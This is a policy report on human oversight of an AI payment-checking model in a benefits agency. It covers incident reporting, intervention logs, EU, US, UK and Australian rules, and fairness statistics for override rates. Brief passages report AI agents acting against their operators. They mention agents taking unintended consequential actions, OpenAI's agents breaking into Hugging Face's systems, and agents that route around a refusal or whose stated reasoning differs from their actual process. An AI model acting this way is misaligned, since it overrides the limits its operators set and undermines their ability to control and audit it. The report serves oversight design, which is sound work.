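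If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, and must stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risk. These requirements are stronger than Australia's advice to be ready to disengage a system, because they specify when agencies must stop.

Agencies can avoid the requirement in two ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after a written finding that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency under pressure to cut fraud could interpret that phrase very broadly. But the chief AI officer can't delegate the decision, must renew each waiver every year and must report it to the budget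 office within 30 days. The agency also has to publish a summary with its reasons, so the public can at least see which safeguards it has set aside.

The memorandum is weaker on independence. Vought encourages agencies to let the official accountable for a system's results accept its risks, and that official will often be the sponsor. The independent reviewer's comments go to the same official. Chief AI officers can step in, for instance by revoking a waiver, but their job also includes promoting AI use.

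M-25-21 doesn't require a route for staff to report incidents. Officers are presumably among the end users who can give feedback, and the agency must use that feedback to inform its decisions about the system. But nobody has to acknowledge a comment, investigate it or protect the person who made it. M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum on buying large language models, comes closer because it calls for a way to let users report outputs that breach its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That memorandum wouldn't cover the payment model, which only scores payments. An American agency could comply with both memoranda and still have the gap that inspectors found at Veterans Affairs.

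### Telling outsiders

Agencies must report some incidents to outside bodies, and the deadline can pass before an investigation has properly started. In the UK, an organisation has 72 hours, including weekends, to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If an officer realises at 4 pm on Friday that she has pasted a bank statement into a public chatbot, the agency has until 4 pm on Monday. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later.

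Australian agencies have up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable if serious harm is likely. Neither country's rule would normally cover the four-weekly wages fault, because the model used accurate data badly but nobody lost the data or saw anything they shouldn't have.

The agency should tell the supplier about the fault within the first few days, even where no law requires it. Other agencies may use the same product, and the supplier may already know of a fix. The agency should also ask the supplier, in the same message, to change nothing until both sides have saved the evidence.

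Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

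Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or probably did. The outer limits run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Latest report to the authority |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |

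The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and if the incident concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that protect them. An agency that builds its own model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, so it would have to meet these deadlines. An incident may also trigger duties under other EU laws. The European Commission's draft guidance covers how they interact, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

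The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main high-risk duties, including those in Article 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include decisions about public benefits. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, and an online edition of the AI Act still gives August 2026 as that article's start date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so until they apply there are no high-risk systems to report on. This fits the date that Latvijas Banka gives.

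Older systems may have even longer to comply. If an agency starts using a model before December 2027, the new duties don't apply at first unless its design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model that went live in 2026 could therefore run for almost four years before anyone had a duty under the Act to report a serious incident.

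### What hospitals learned from incident reports

A study published in 2007 by Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared incident reports with patients' case notes for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. The two sources together revealed 324 patient safety incidents, of which the reporting system had recorded 54. Incidents had harmed the patient in 110 of the admissions, and the system had recorded only six of those.

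In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86 per cent of the events that harmed a sample of older and disabled patients. Staff hadn't thought they needed to report most of the missing events, which is a strong argument for giving examples of what to report on the form.

Under-reporting is probably worse for AI in a benefits agency than for falls in a hospital, because a nurse sees the patient fall, while an officer who confirms a model's mistaken flag never sees the claimant's rent payment fail. An agency that receives four reports in a year learns very little from them about how many people its model harmed, so it should also check a random sample of decisions.

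Even when staff report an event, the hospital may not change much. Of 40 reported events in the American review, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change of policy. Not every event calls for a new policy, so five may not be as bad as it looks. But patient safety experts interviewed by Imogen Mitchell and colleagues for a 2016 study said that hospitals processed reports poorly and took too little visible action. A benefits agency that can afford either a polished reporting app or two more investigators, but not both, should therefore hire the investigators.

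### Central registers

A single agency may never receive enough reports to recognise a rare fault. Suppose 12 agencies use the same payroll-matching product, and a fault in it leads to one clear report a year at each. Every agency would see what looked like an isolated error. A central register would receive 12 reports a year about the same product, and the register's staff could warn all 12 agencies.

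For this to work, the register's staff need to know which agencies use which systems. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the UK's technology department kept a register of AI systems across government. The minister's reply, which appears on Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government is phasing in this standard, which requires departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. The records describe the tools and don't cover what went wrong with them, but they would help someone find the other users of a faulty tool if they named the product and version and every department had published.

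The United States has a similar gap. M-25-21 requires most agencies to list their AI uses every year and publish a version of the list. Agencies also report waivers to the budget office, but the memo does not require them to report incidents to it. Australia's minimum conditions for responsible use do not include reporting incidents to a central body either.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed in 2024 that the UK government set up a system for reporting incidents in its use of AI in public services. It suggested building the system on the existing transparency records, which would be cheap because departments already have to fill them in. There is now some precedent for a government body disclosing its own incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the UK's AI minister told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents took consequential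 actions their operators did not intend. The government's own AI Security Institute had reported one of them.

A benefits agency would miss most of what it needs to learn if its register covered only dramatic failures. GovAI recommends that AI developers also be required to report near misses, partly because of a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. A government register could easily have the same problems if its reporting threshold is high and nobody investigates the reports or shares the lessons.

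Agencies also have reasons not to send reports to the register. A central record of system faults would interest attackers, and journalists could request it under freedom of information law. The register could reduce the security risk by leaving out case files and security details, and asking only for the product and version, the type of fault, the number of people affected and the fix. Press attention is harder to avoid, and a public body should expect some scrutiny. But whoever runs the register should not rank agencies by how many incidents they report. Judging by the hospital studies, an agency with 60 reports may well be safer than one with none, and a ranking would give it a reason to stop reporting.

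## What to record when a person intervenes, and whether to record it every time

Before an agency can keep an intervention log, it has to decide which acts to record and in how much detail.

The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies document "any interventions that occur" but doesn't define them. The stated purpose makmore sense if the record includes everyday decisions, such as an officer releasing a flagged payment. A project team could reasonably conclude that it only has to record the rare occasions when someone switches the model off, but an agency that pauses its model twice a year would then have almost nothing to compare for consistency. Under the same guidance, agencies should consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning wherever a decision requires discretion and judgement, which also supports the broader reading.

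### Four kinds of intervention

An agency that adopts the broad reading still shouldn't put everything under one label, because different acts leave different traces.

| Intervention | Example in the benefits agency | What the record needs besides the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Override a case | An officer releases a flagged payment | The output she decided against |
| Correct an input | An officer deletes a wage that payroll data list twice | The old and new values, and the output before and after |
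| Send for second review | An officer passes a doubtful flag to a senior colleague | Both opinions, and how long the recipient waited |
| Pause or change the system | An executive stops flags on people paid every four weeks | Who had the authority, the start and end times, and the cases affected |

Corrections are the interventions most easily lost from the record. Once the officer deletes the duplicate wage, the model recalculates, the flag disappears and the payment goes out. Unless the software kept the old figure, the record shows only that the officer's decision matched the model's output. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), covered such corrections in a 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, which suggests that organisations ask whether staff can "disregard, complement or correct" the algorithm's data. In one of its examples,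 a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud, but a person would quickly recognise it as a typing error.

Some systems don't let staff correct anything. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office, the country's interior ministry, over a border watch-list system called Helios (*Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026). Border staff could no longer amend a wrong record and had to report it to whoever owned the source data. They had no dedicated way to do so and were told to leave personal information out of such reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong. In the system's first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer act on them. The ICO did not describe Helios as AI, but an AI-assisted system could easily have the same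 fault. If officers can't correct an input themselves, the log should at least include their request and the date the data's owner dealt with it.

A second review delays the decision, and the recipient may be waiting for rent money in the meantime. The review is a useful check only if the senior colleague forms her own view, so the record should show whether she saw the first officer's opinion before giving hers.

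The Australian guidance is more precise about pauses and other changes to a system than about individual cases. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of its technical standard for AI, audit logs may record who modified a system's operation, under what authority and why, along with the system's version. A team leader's instruction to ignore one type of flag for a week belongs in the same record, because a reviewer might otherwise mistake 900 identical releases for 900 independent judgements.

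### What one entry contains

Here is how the record might look for one of the 23 payments that the officer released after the model misread four-weekly wages:

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Flag 4471-882 | Software |
| System | Payment-check model, version 3.2, flagging threshold 60 | Software |
| Input | Payroll $1,600, declared $800 (link to the stored data) | Software |
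| Output shown | Score 87, "earnings above declared amount" | Software |
| Type of act | Override | Software |
| Decision | Payment released | Officer |
| Reason code | Income covers a longer period | Officer |
| Note | "Paid every four weeks. Last two declarations add up to the payroll figure" | Officer, optional |
| Responsible | Officer 0217, payments officer, office 12 | Software |
| Times | Opened 9.14 am, decided 9.20 am, 22 October 2026 | Software |
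| Effect | Payment sent on time | Software |
| Later result | Release correct, according to the investigation of 9 November 2026 | Risk unit |

The officer fills in three of the 12 fields, and one of those is optional. The software should store the output exactly as it appeared on her screen, including any warning, because a reviewer needs to know what she saw to judge her decision. It should also keep the input data as they stood that morning, because payroll records change, and a reviewer who looks up the case in March may find figures that make a sensible decision look careless.

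The reason codes need to distinguish at least three reasons why officers release flags: the model or its data are wrong, the officer has information the model lacks, or the rules allow an exception, for example for hardship. An agency that lumps these together can't tell whether officers are correcting the model or making exceptions. The list also needs a code for judgement based on a conversation. The AP points out that a person often can't explain her judgement as clearly as an algorithm's numerical score. Its draft describes an assessor who is convinced after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership, then begins to doubt this because the algorithm has given the candidate a 9. If the only codes describe factual errors, an officer in that position has to choose a false one or accept the algorithm's score.

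The last field matters because a person's override can be wrong. Staff should add later results, such as a successful appeal, without changing the original entry.

### Why accepted recommendations belong in the record

A log that contains only interventions has no denominator. Suppose two offices each released 600 flagged payments last month. One received 1,000 flags and the other 6,000, so their override rates were 60 per cent and 10 per cent, but their logs would look the same. (Whether the difference is unfair depends partly on the cases each office received.)

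Most of the harm also occurs when officers accept a flag. A log of releases would include the officer's 23 good decisions on four-weekly wages but omit the three that delayed someone's money. It would also omit all 2,900 people whose payments the agency wrongly held, since an officer had accepted the model's flag in each case. The intervention log is therefore best kept as part of a record with one entry for every recommendation.

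A flag that nobody opened before payday needs its own label. If the software counts it as accepted, the record will wrongly show that someone decided to accept it. A log of recommendations also can't reveal much about payments the model failed to flag, so the agency has to check a random sample of unflagged payments separately.

### How a form can bias the record

The UK Home Office's immigration enforcement staff use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends which case to deal with next and what action to consider. Staff then accept or reject each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reported that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and had longer to change a rejection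 than an acceptance. The group argued that this pushes staff with heavy backlogs towards accepting.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office's account of IPIC, given during a dispute over what the department had to disclose. The Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The department said IPIC "is not trained", so it applies written rules instead of learning from data.

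None of this contradicts the claim about written reasons. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and the ICO ruled that it could. It did not decide whether the tool's design favours accepting its recommendations. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that Privacy International later filed a complaint about IPIC and a second tool, alleging that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office was still testing or using IPIC in October, when Chiusi (2026) surveyed its tools for *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group.

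If Privacy International has read the documents correctly, the form affects the record as well as the decisions. An officer with a mild doubt and 40 cases left may accept because rejecting would take another minute of typing. An auditor then finds a written reason for every rejection, some of them weak, and warns staff to take more care when they reject, but he has nothing comparable to criticise in the acceptances. If an officer realises a day later that she was wrong to accept, the tool may no longer let her record that. The measured rate of agreement would partly reflect the extra effort needed to disagree.

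The Home Office's reply also points to a problem with relying on IPIC's log alone. If staff enter the actual decision in another system, the log shows what they clicked but not what happened to the person. The benefits agency would need to use the same case number in the model's records and in its payment system.

A fair form would require the same effort for either answer, such as one reason code. If an agency wants more writing, it should require this for the decision that hurts the recipient, whatever the model recommended. For example, an officer would have to write a sentence to hold a payment but only choose a code to release it. This would tilt some doubtful cases towards release and cause a few overpayments, but the agency would know the direction of the bias.

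### What regulators and governments ask for

The ICO's expectations are the closest match to the log described here. In *Human review*, a section of its AI audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Separately, it expects them to log reviewers' decisions generally, including the considerations behind each final decision. The ICO is concerned that reviewers' own mistakes could corrupt the system and carry over into its future decisions. The benefits model has this weakness, since it uses past corrections in its scores. The ICO therefore also wants organisations to be able to re-review or overturn decisions if they have "one rogue human reviewer".

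In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist calls for institutions to record and analyse every override and to audit a sample of decision logs (for example, 10 per cent), including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance.

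The EDPS checklist lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, which is reasonable for a system as a whole. A very high rate may show that the model isn't fit for use, and the EDPS says that a system needing frequent intervention shouldn't be in production. But if managers set a target rate for individual officers, the officers will meet it and the managers will learn nothing from the figure.

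Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they start using an automated decision system. It includes questions on whether people can override the system's decisions and whether there is a process to log the times they do. Positive answers earn mitigation points, and a department with at least 80 per cent of the available points can reduce the system's impact score by 15 per cent. This gives departments an incentive to have a log, but the points don't depend on whether the log contains anything useful or whether anyone reads it.

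Unlike all of these, the AP's draft contains open questions for the people who design and carry out reviews, such as on what basis and in what ways they may go against the algorithm. The draft warns that it is not a checklist. An agency would do well to answer these questions before it builds a log, because officers can't record an option they don't have.

The State of Oregon's template, *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), requires the least recording. A review log is necessary only "if deemed appropriate", and in many cases an existing step such as signing a document or closing a ticket is enough. Staff may check a sample when they process large batches. The template's worked example is a low-risk internal use that doesn't affect anyone's rights, and the state requires more detailed planning for uses it has flagged as higher-risk. The template is sensible for an official who uses AI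 to summarise a meeting. It would not be enough for the benefits agency, because a closed ticket shows that someone approved the result but not what the model recommended or whether that person changed anything.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these with binding rules on how long to keep logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. For uses such as public benefits, these duties start in December 2027.

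However, the Act's logging rules mainly cover what the system does. Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to show that they did so, or why. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. A benefits agency could therefore buy a system whose compliant logs record a score of 87 but nothing about the officer who released the payment. The agency should ask in the contract for log fields that record human interventions and the reasons for them.

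### The case for recording every decision

A sample tends to miss rare problems. If the agency kept records of only a random 10 per cent of decisions, the chance that none of a group of *n* related decisions would be recorded is 0.9 to the power *n*. For the three flags that the officer wrongly confirmed, that is about 73 per cent. The sample would probably include some of her 26 flags on four-weekly wages (the chance of missing them all is about 6 per cent), but on average it would include only two or three, too few for anyone to see a pattern.

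An appeal concerns one particular decision. If the agency records reasons for only a 10 per cent sample of decisions, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has no record of why a given recipient's payment stopped. The officer who made the decision is unlikely to remember. If she decides 300 flags a fortnight, she will have dealt with almost 2,000 others by the time an appeal arrives three months later. Any explanation she writes then will be a reconstruction, probably based on what would have been a good reason.

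Agencies must also be able to explain their decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency advises them to consider whether they can obtain the inputs, the logic behind an individual output, and automatic event records that make it possible to trace how the system worked. A reason code such as "income covers a longer period" is much less than a legal statement of reasons, but it would give an official who has to write one reliable evidence from the day of the decision.

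A complete record can protect officers too. If the agency later blames an officer for releasing an overpayment, she can use the record to show that the explanation on her screen was misleading or that her team leader had told everyone to ignore that type of flag.

### What complete logging costs

The most obvious drawback of recording is the time it takes, which depends almost entirely on how much officers have to type. Suppose 400 officers each decide 300 flags a fortnight, or 120,000 in total. If every decision needed a written reason that took two minutes, officers would spend 4,000 hours a fortnight on the log, which is the work of about 53 full-time staff. A reason code that takes five seconds would use about 170 hours, the work of a little over two staff. The software can record the output, the times and the decision automatically.

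A more serious objection is that managers could use the log to monitor staff. The sample entry shows that officer 0217 spent six minutes on a case, and a manager could use thousands of such entries to rank staff by speed. Officers would then have reason to hurry, or to leave a file open when they weren't working on it. The risk is greatest for the boldest interventions. In Robodebt, a compulsory log might have revealed at once that Tenille Collins had, by her own account, authorised switching off some automatic debts, or it might have deterred her from doing so. The EDPS suggests a formal way for operators to halt an entire system when they suspect a wider fault, "without risk of reprisal", and a log of pauses needs a similar guarantee.

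The agency can reduce the problem by replacing officers' names with codes in the version that analysts see, and by letting only the risk or integrity unit match the codes to names. It should also ban using the log to rate individual officers' performance. It can't remove identities altogether, because it must be able to catch an officer who releases her brother's payments.

Defensive acceptance is closely related. An officer may agree with the model because she would be held responsible for a bad override but could blame the model for a bad acceptance. Recording both kinds of decision in the same way removes part of this incentive. Managers also have to review bad acceptances as seriously as bad overrides, or staff will soon learn that wrongly accepting is safer for them than wrongly overriding.

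If officers have to write a sentence for every decision, they will almost certainly be pasting boilerplate such as "file reviewed, flag appropriate" into every case by the second week. A writing assistant would make this worse, since it could produce 300 different, plausible reasons that no officer had thought of. Officers may also click short codes without thinking, but nobody will mistake a code for careful reasoning.

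An agency therefore needs to check whether the reviews behind the entries are real. The ICO suggests mystery shopping, in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to see whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. The EDPS suggests planting simulated errors, as long as this doesn't affect real people or impair operators' work. In the benefits agency, a test case might pair a score of 95 with a file that plainly shows the declared earnings were right. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) notes that interviewing people and watching them use a system can give better insights than surveys, though surveys are cheaper. An observer who spends an afternoon beside two officers might learn that everyone chooses the first code on the list because the menu is slow.

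The log also creates a new store of sensitive information. Officers will type things like "husband in hospital" in the notes field, and a few will add opinions about recipients that they would not put in a letter. Linking to the original documents is safer than copying them into the log, and a short warning beside the notes field could discourage such remarks.

Data protection principles favour deleting personal information that the agency no longer needs, but a person may discover a mistake years later. An agency that can raise debts from five years back, as in Robodebt, should keep its own reasons for at least as long. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would be far too short. An Australian agency may not be free to choose a period, since the National Archives sets how long agencies must keep Commonwealth records.

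### When there are too few people to review

Staff cuts threaten the human review that the log is supposed to record. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, but would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

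Rojas was talking about IT and network security, where a mistaken action may be easy to reverse, not about decisions on people's incomes. But a benefits agency could face the same pressure. If it lost 100 of its 400 officers and the number of flags stayed the same, each remaining officer would have 400 flags a fortnight instead of 300, and the average time per flag would fall from 15 minutes to about 11. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and the EDPS suggests a maximum for each shift.

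Cuts are a good reason not to make officers type more, but they are a weak argument against automatic records. If the typical time spent on a flag falls from six minutes to 20 seconds, managers can see this in the log and raise the flagging threshold, hire people or admit that the decisions are in effect automated. Without the log, the agency could go on telling courts and recipients that an official considers every case.

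### Choosing how much to log

An agency doesn't have to choose between writing an essay on every case and recording nothing. Here is how the main options would work out for the benefits agency's 120,000 flags a fortnight:

| Approach | What the agency gets | What it misses | Officers' time each fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic capture of every decision | The output, the decision, the times and who decided | Why the officer decided as she did | Almost none |
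| A reason code for every decision | A rough cause that software can count | Detail, and any reason not on the list | About 170 hours |
| A written reason for a random 5 per cent | Detail from ordinary cases | The reasons in most individual cases | About 200 hours |
| A written reason for high-risk acts | Detail where a mistake would do most damage | Problems in cases that looked routine | Little extra, if the reason is already in a letter |

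The options work best together. Automatic capture gives the agency its denominator and a basic record of every appeal. Codes separate faults in the model from exceptions under the rules. A random sample can reveal problems that the codes don't cover, but only if it includes acceptances and the officer sees the request for a written reason only after entering her decision. If she knows in advance that a case is in the sample, she will probably take more care than usual.

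High-risk acts include every pause or change to the system and every decision to hold a payment. When the agency holds a payment, it already has to write to the recipient asking for documents, and a sentence in that letter saying specifically what doesn't match can also serve as the reason in the log. On these assumptions, the arrangement would take about 370 hours a fortnight, equivalent to five of the agency's 400 officers. That seems reasonable for a system that can cut off people's incomes. It would be excessive for a tool that transcribes meetings, where Oregon's approach of relying on an existing sign-off is enough.

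Logging interventions by risk alone takes little work, but it works only if the agency already knows where the risks are. Almost nobody would have classed a flag on a supermarket worker's monthly wages as high-risk before the officer noticed the pattern.

### When AI agents take many steps

The payment model makes one recommendation per case, and an officer responds to it. An AI agent can take a series of actions by itself. It might compare payroll data with declarations, write to an employer, read the reply, update the recipient's file, draft a letter to her and then recommend a hold. If each case involved 40 steps, the agency's 120,000 flags would generate 4.8 million steps a fortnight. Officers couldn't accept or reject each of them, and an override rate based on steps would be close to zero however badly the agent performed.

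Australia published extra rules for AI agents in June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) said they would let authorised staff monitor an agent in real time, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it. The agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires human oversight, which can include reviews at key stages and a way to intervene before irreversible or high-risk actions. It also advises agencies to capture the information they need for their records, including the prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow.

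The natural unit for the log is the checkpoint, where the agent stops and a person has to approve, change or refuse what it plans to do. The benefits agency might set one checkpoint before any letter is sent and another before any change to a payment. Its override rate would be the share of checkpoints at which an officer changed or refused the plan. Officers might also step in between checkpoints, and the agency should count those interventions separately. Software would record the agent's other steps automatically and link them to the same case.

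An entry about an agent also has to show what the agent had done before the person intervened. If an officer stops it at step 30, the letter it sent to the recipient's employer at step 12 has still gone out, and someone may have to write to the employer again. The log should also show what the agent did next, because after a refusal it might reach the same result another way. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor* covers some of this. It says agencies may track the sequence of an agent's actions and its interactions with other agents, and should set up a central "control tower", which may include audit trails.

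Agents can make a human approval look more meaningful than it was. The officer at the final checkpoint may see a tidy summary based on a payslip the agent misread at step 3. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* warns that errors may occur at every step without direct human validation. So the log should record which steps and documents the officer opened, as well as that she clicked "approve". The agency may also store the agent's written reasoning, as the Digital Transformation Agency suggests, but this reasoning can differ from what produced the result and may contain personal details. A reviewer should give more weight to the record of what the agent read, sent and changed.

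## Checking the log for consistency and fairness

Once an agency records every recommendation, including those that officers accept, a reviewer can check the record for consistency and fairness between groups. Decisions are consistent if similar cases get similar results, regardless of which officer or office handles them or when. They are fair if no group, such as women, gets worse results than others without a good reason.

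An agency can have consistency without fairness, or the reverse. If officers ignored the files and released every tenth flagged payment, women and men would have the same release rate, but two cleaners with identical payslips could get opposite results. If officers instead held every payment where the recipient's payslip was in a foreign language, they would be consistent, but recent migrants would wait longer for their money.

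Some inconsistency is deliberate. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (*Better together?*, 2025) found that one argument for human oversight of AI is empathy, because a person can take someone's circumstances into account. An officer does this when she releases a payment because the recipient's husband is in hospital, but the figures then show that she treated two similar flags differently. If she chose the reason code for hardship, a reviewer can compare her decision with other officers' decisions in hardship cases.

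### A gap between two groups

The basic measure is the override rate:

override rate = overrides ÷ all recommendations of the same kind, including accepted ones

In the benefits agency, an officer overrides the model by releasing a payment it flagged. Suppose the model flags 10,000 payments in one region, 6,000 to women (group A) and 4,000 to men (group B). Officers release 720 of the women's payments, or 12 per cent, and 280 of the men's, or 7 per cent.

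The reviewer first needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. If officers really treated both groups alike, the best estimate of their release rate would be 1,000 in 10,000, or 10 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far apart the two rates would typically drift by chance, would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.0061, or 0.61 percentage points

The actual gap of 5 points is about eight standard errors. Analysts usually take notice at two, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The formula assumes that flags are independent, which isn't true if the model flags the same person every fortnight. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a fairness check on a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments. That check, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), dealt with this problem by including only one randomly chosen request per claimant.

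A gap this large still doesn't prove that officers are biased. They may be more lenient with women, or the model may make more mistakes about women and officers may be correcting them. The gap could also come from case mix, the blend of different types of case in each group. The reviewer can test this by splitting the flags by the reason that officers saw on the screen:

| Reason for the flag | Released, group A (women) | Released, group B (men) |
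|---|---|---|
| Income mismatch | 630 of 4,200 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Address mismatch | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 160 of 3,200 (5%) |
| All flags | 720 of 6,000 (12%) | 280 of 4,000 (7%) |

The gap between women and men disappears within each type of flag. It arises because officers release income flags three times as often as address flags, and income flags make up 70 per cent of the women's total but only 20 per cent of the men's. On this evidence, the officers treat women and men alike, and the next question is why the model flags them for different reasons.

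To answer it, the reviewer needs to know how many payments the model checked. Suppose it checked 100,000 for women and 100,000 for men. It would then have raised income flags on 4.2 per cent of the women's payments and 0.8 per cent of the men's, perhaps because more women work irregular hours as carers and cleaners. Officers judged 720 flags on women and 280 on men to be wrong, so the model wrongly picked out between two and three women for every man. The system as a whole may be unfair even though the officers are consistent.

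Case mix can hide a gap as well as create one. If officers had released 25 per cent of the men's income flags and 8.75 per cent of their address flags, the men's overall rate would also have been 12 per cent, even though women did worse on both types of flag.

It also distorts comparisons over time. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the overpayment rate in Universal Credit, a large British benefit, fell by 1.2 percentage points in a year, while the rate across all benefits fell by only 0.1 points. Universal Credit still had one of the highest overpayment rates, and its share of spending had grown.

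The reviewer should split the flags only by factors that ought to affect the decision, and choose those factors before she sees the results. The model generates the reason for each flag, so splitting by reason is a fair way to compare officers, but it can't show that the model is fair. If she also split by occupation, hours and postcode, she could probably make almost any gap disappear, including one caused by discrimination.

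### Checking the model itself

DWP calculated two rates for each group of claimants: the share of requests that the model referred to an official as high risk, and the share of those referrals in which the official then refused the payment. It treated a refusal as a sign that the referral was correct. For each rate, it divided the group's figure by that of the largest comparable group. It called a ratio notable if it fell outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 (the "four-fifths rule"), and used 95 per cent confidence intervals to test whether chance could explain it. Some of the results were:

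| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

DWP saw it as a good sign if both ratios moved in the same direction, because the model would then be referring a group more often where officials found more fraud. The model failed this test for people aged 55 to 65. It referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were much less likely to be correct. DWP decided to retrain the model to try to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

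The test seems too lenient about couples. DWP assessed the result as good because both of their ratios are below 1, yet a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant. DWP reported only the ratios, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. If the model referred 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants and half of those referrals were correct, it would refer 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and about 10 of those referrals would be correct. That would mean 73 mistaken referrals for couples and 50 for single claimants.

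An agency should therefore also count mistaken flags per payment checked. On that measure, non-UK nationals faced more than twice as many mistaken referrals as UK nationals, even though referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Each mistaken referral probably did little harm, since the median delay for requests that officials later approved was one day. The same ratios would matter much more in the benefits agency, where a held payment can be weeks late.

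### Comparing officers and offices

Suppose each officer has decided 200 similar flags and the average override rate is 10 per cent, or 20 releases. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. Roughly 95 per cent of officers should fall within two standard deviations of the average, between about 6 and 14 per cent, or 12 to 28 releases. An officer with 44 releases, or with none, is so far outside this range that someone should look at her cases.

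Among 400 officers, though, nearly 20 would fall outside the range by chance. Setting the limits at three standard deviations, or roughly 4 to 16 per cent, would cut that to one or two.

Officers rarely have equal numbers of flags. The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended a chart for this problem in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). It plots each institution's rate against a measure of its precision, such as the number of cases, and draws limits on either side of the target that narrow as precision increases. For the benefits agency, limits of two standard deviations would run from about 1.5 to 18.5 per cent for an officer with 50 flags, and from 8.7 to 11.3 per cent for one with 2,000. Managers can then see which officers have unusual rates without ranking everyone in a league table, a practice that the letter *Funnel plots for institutional comparison*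 calls "spurious".

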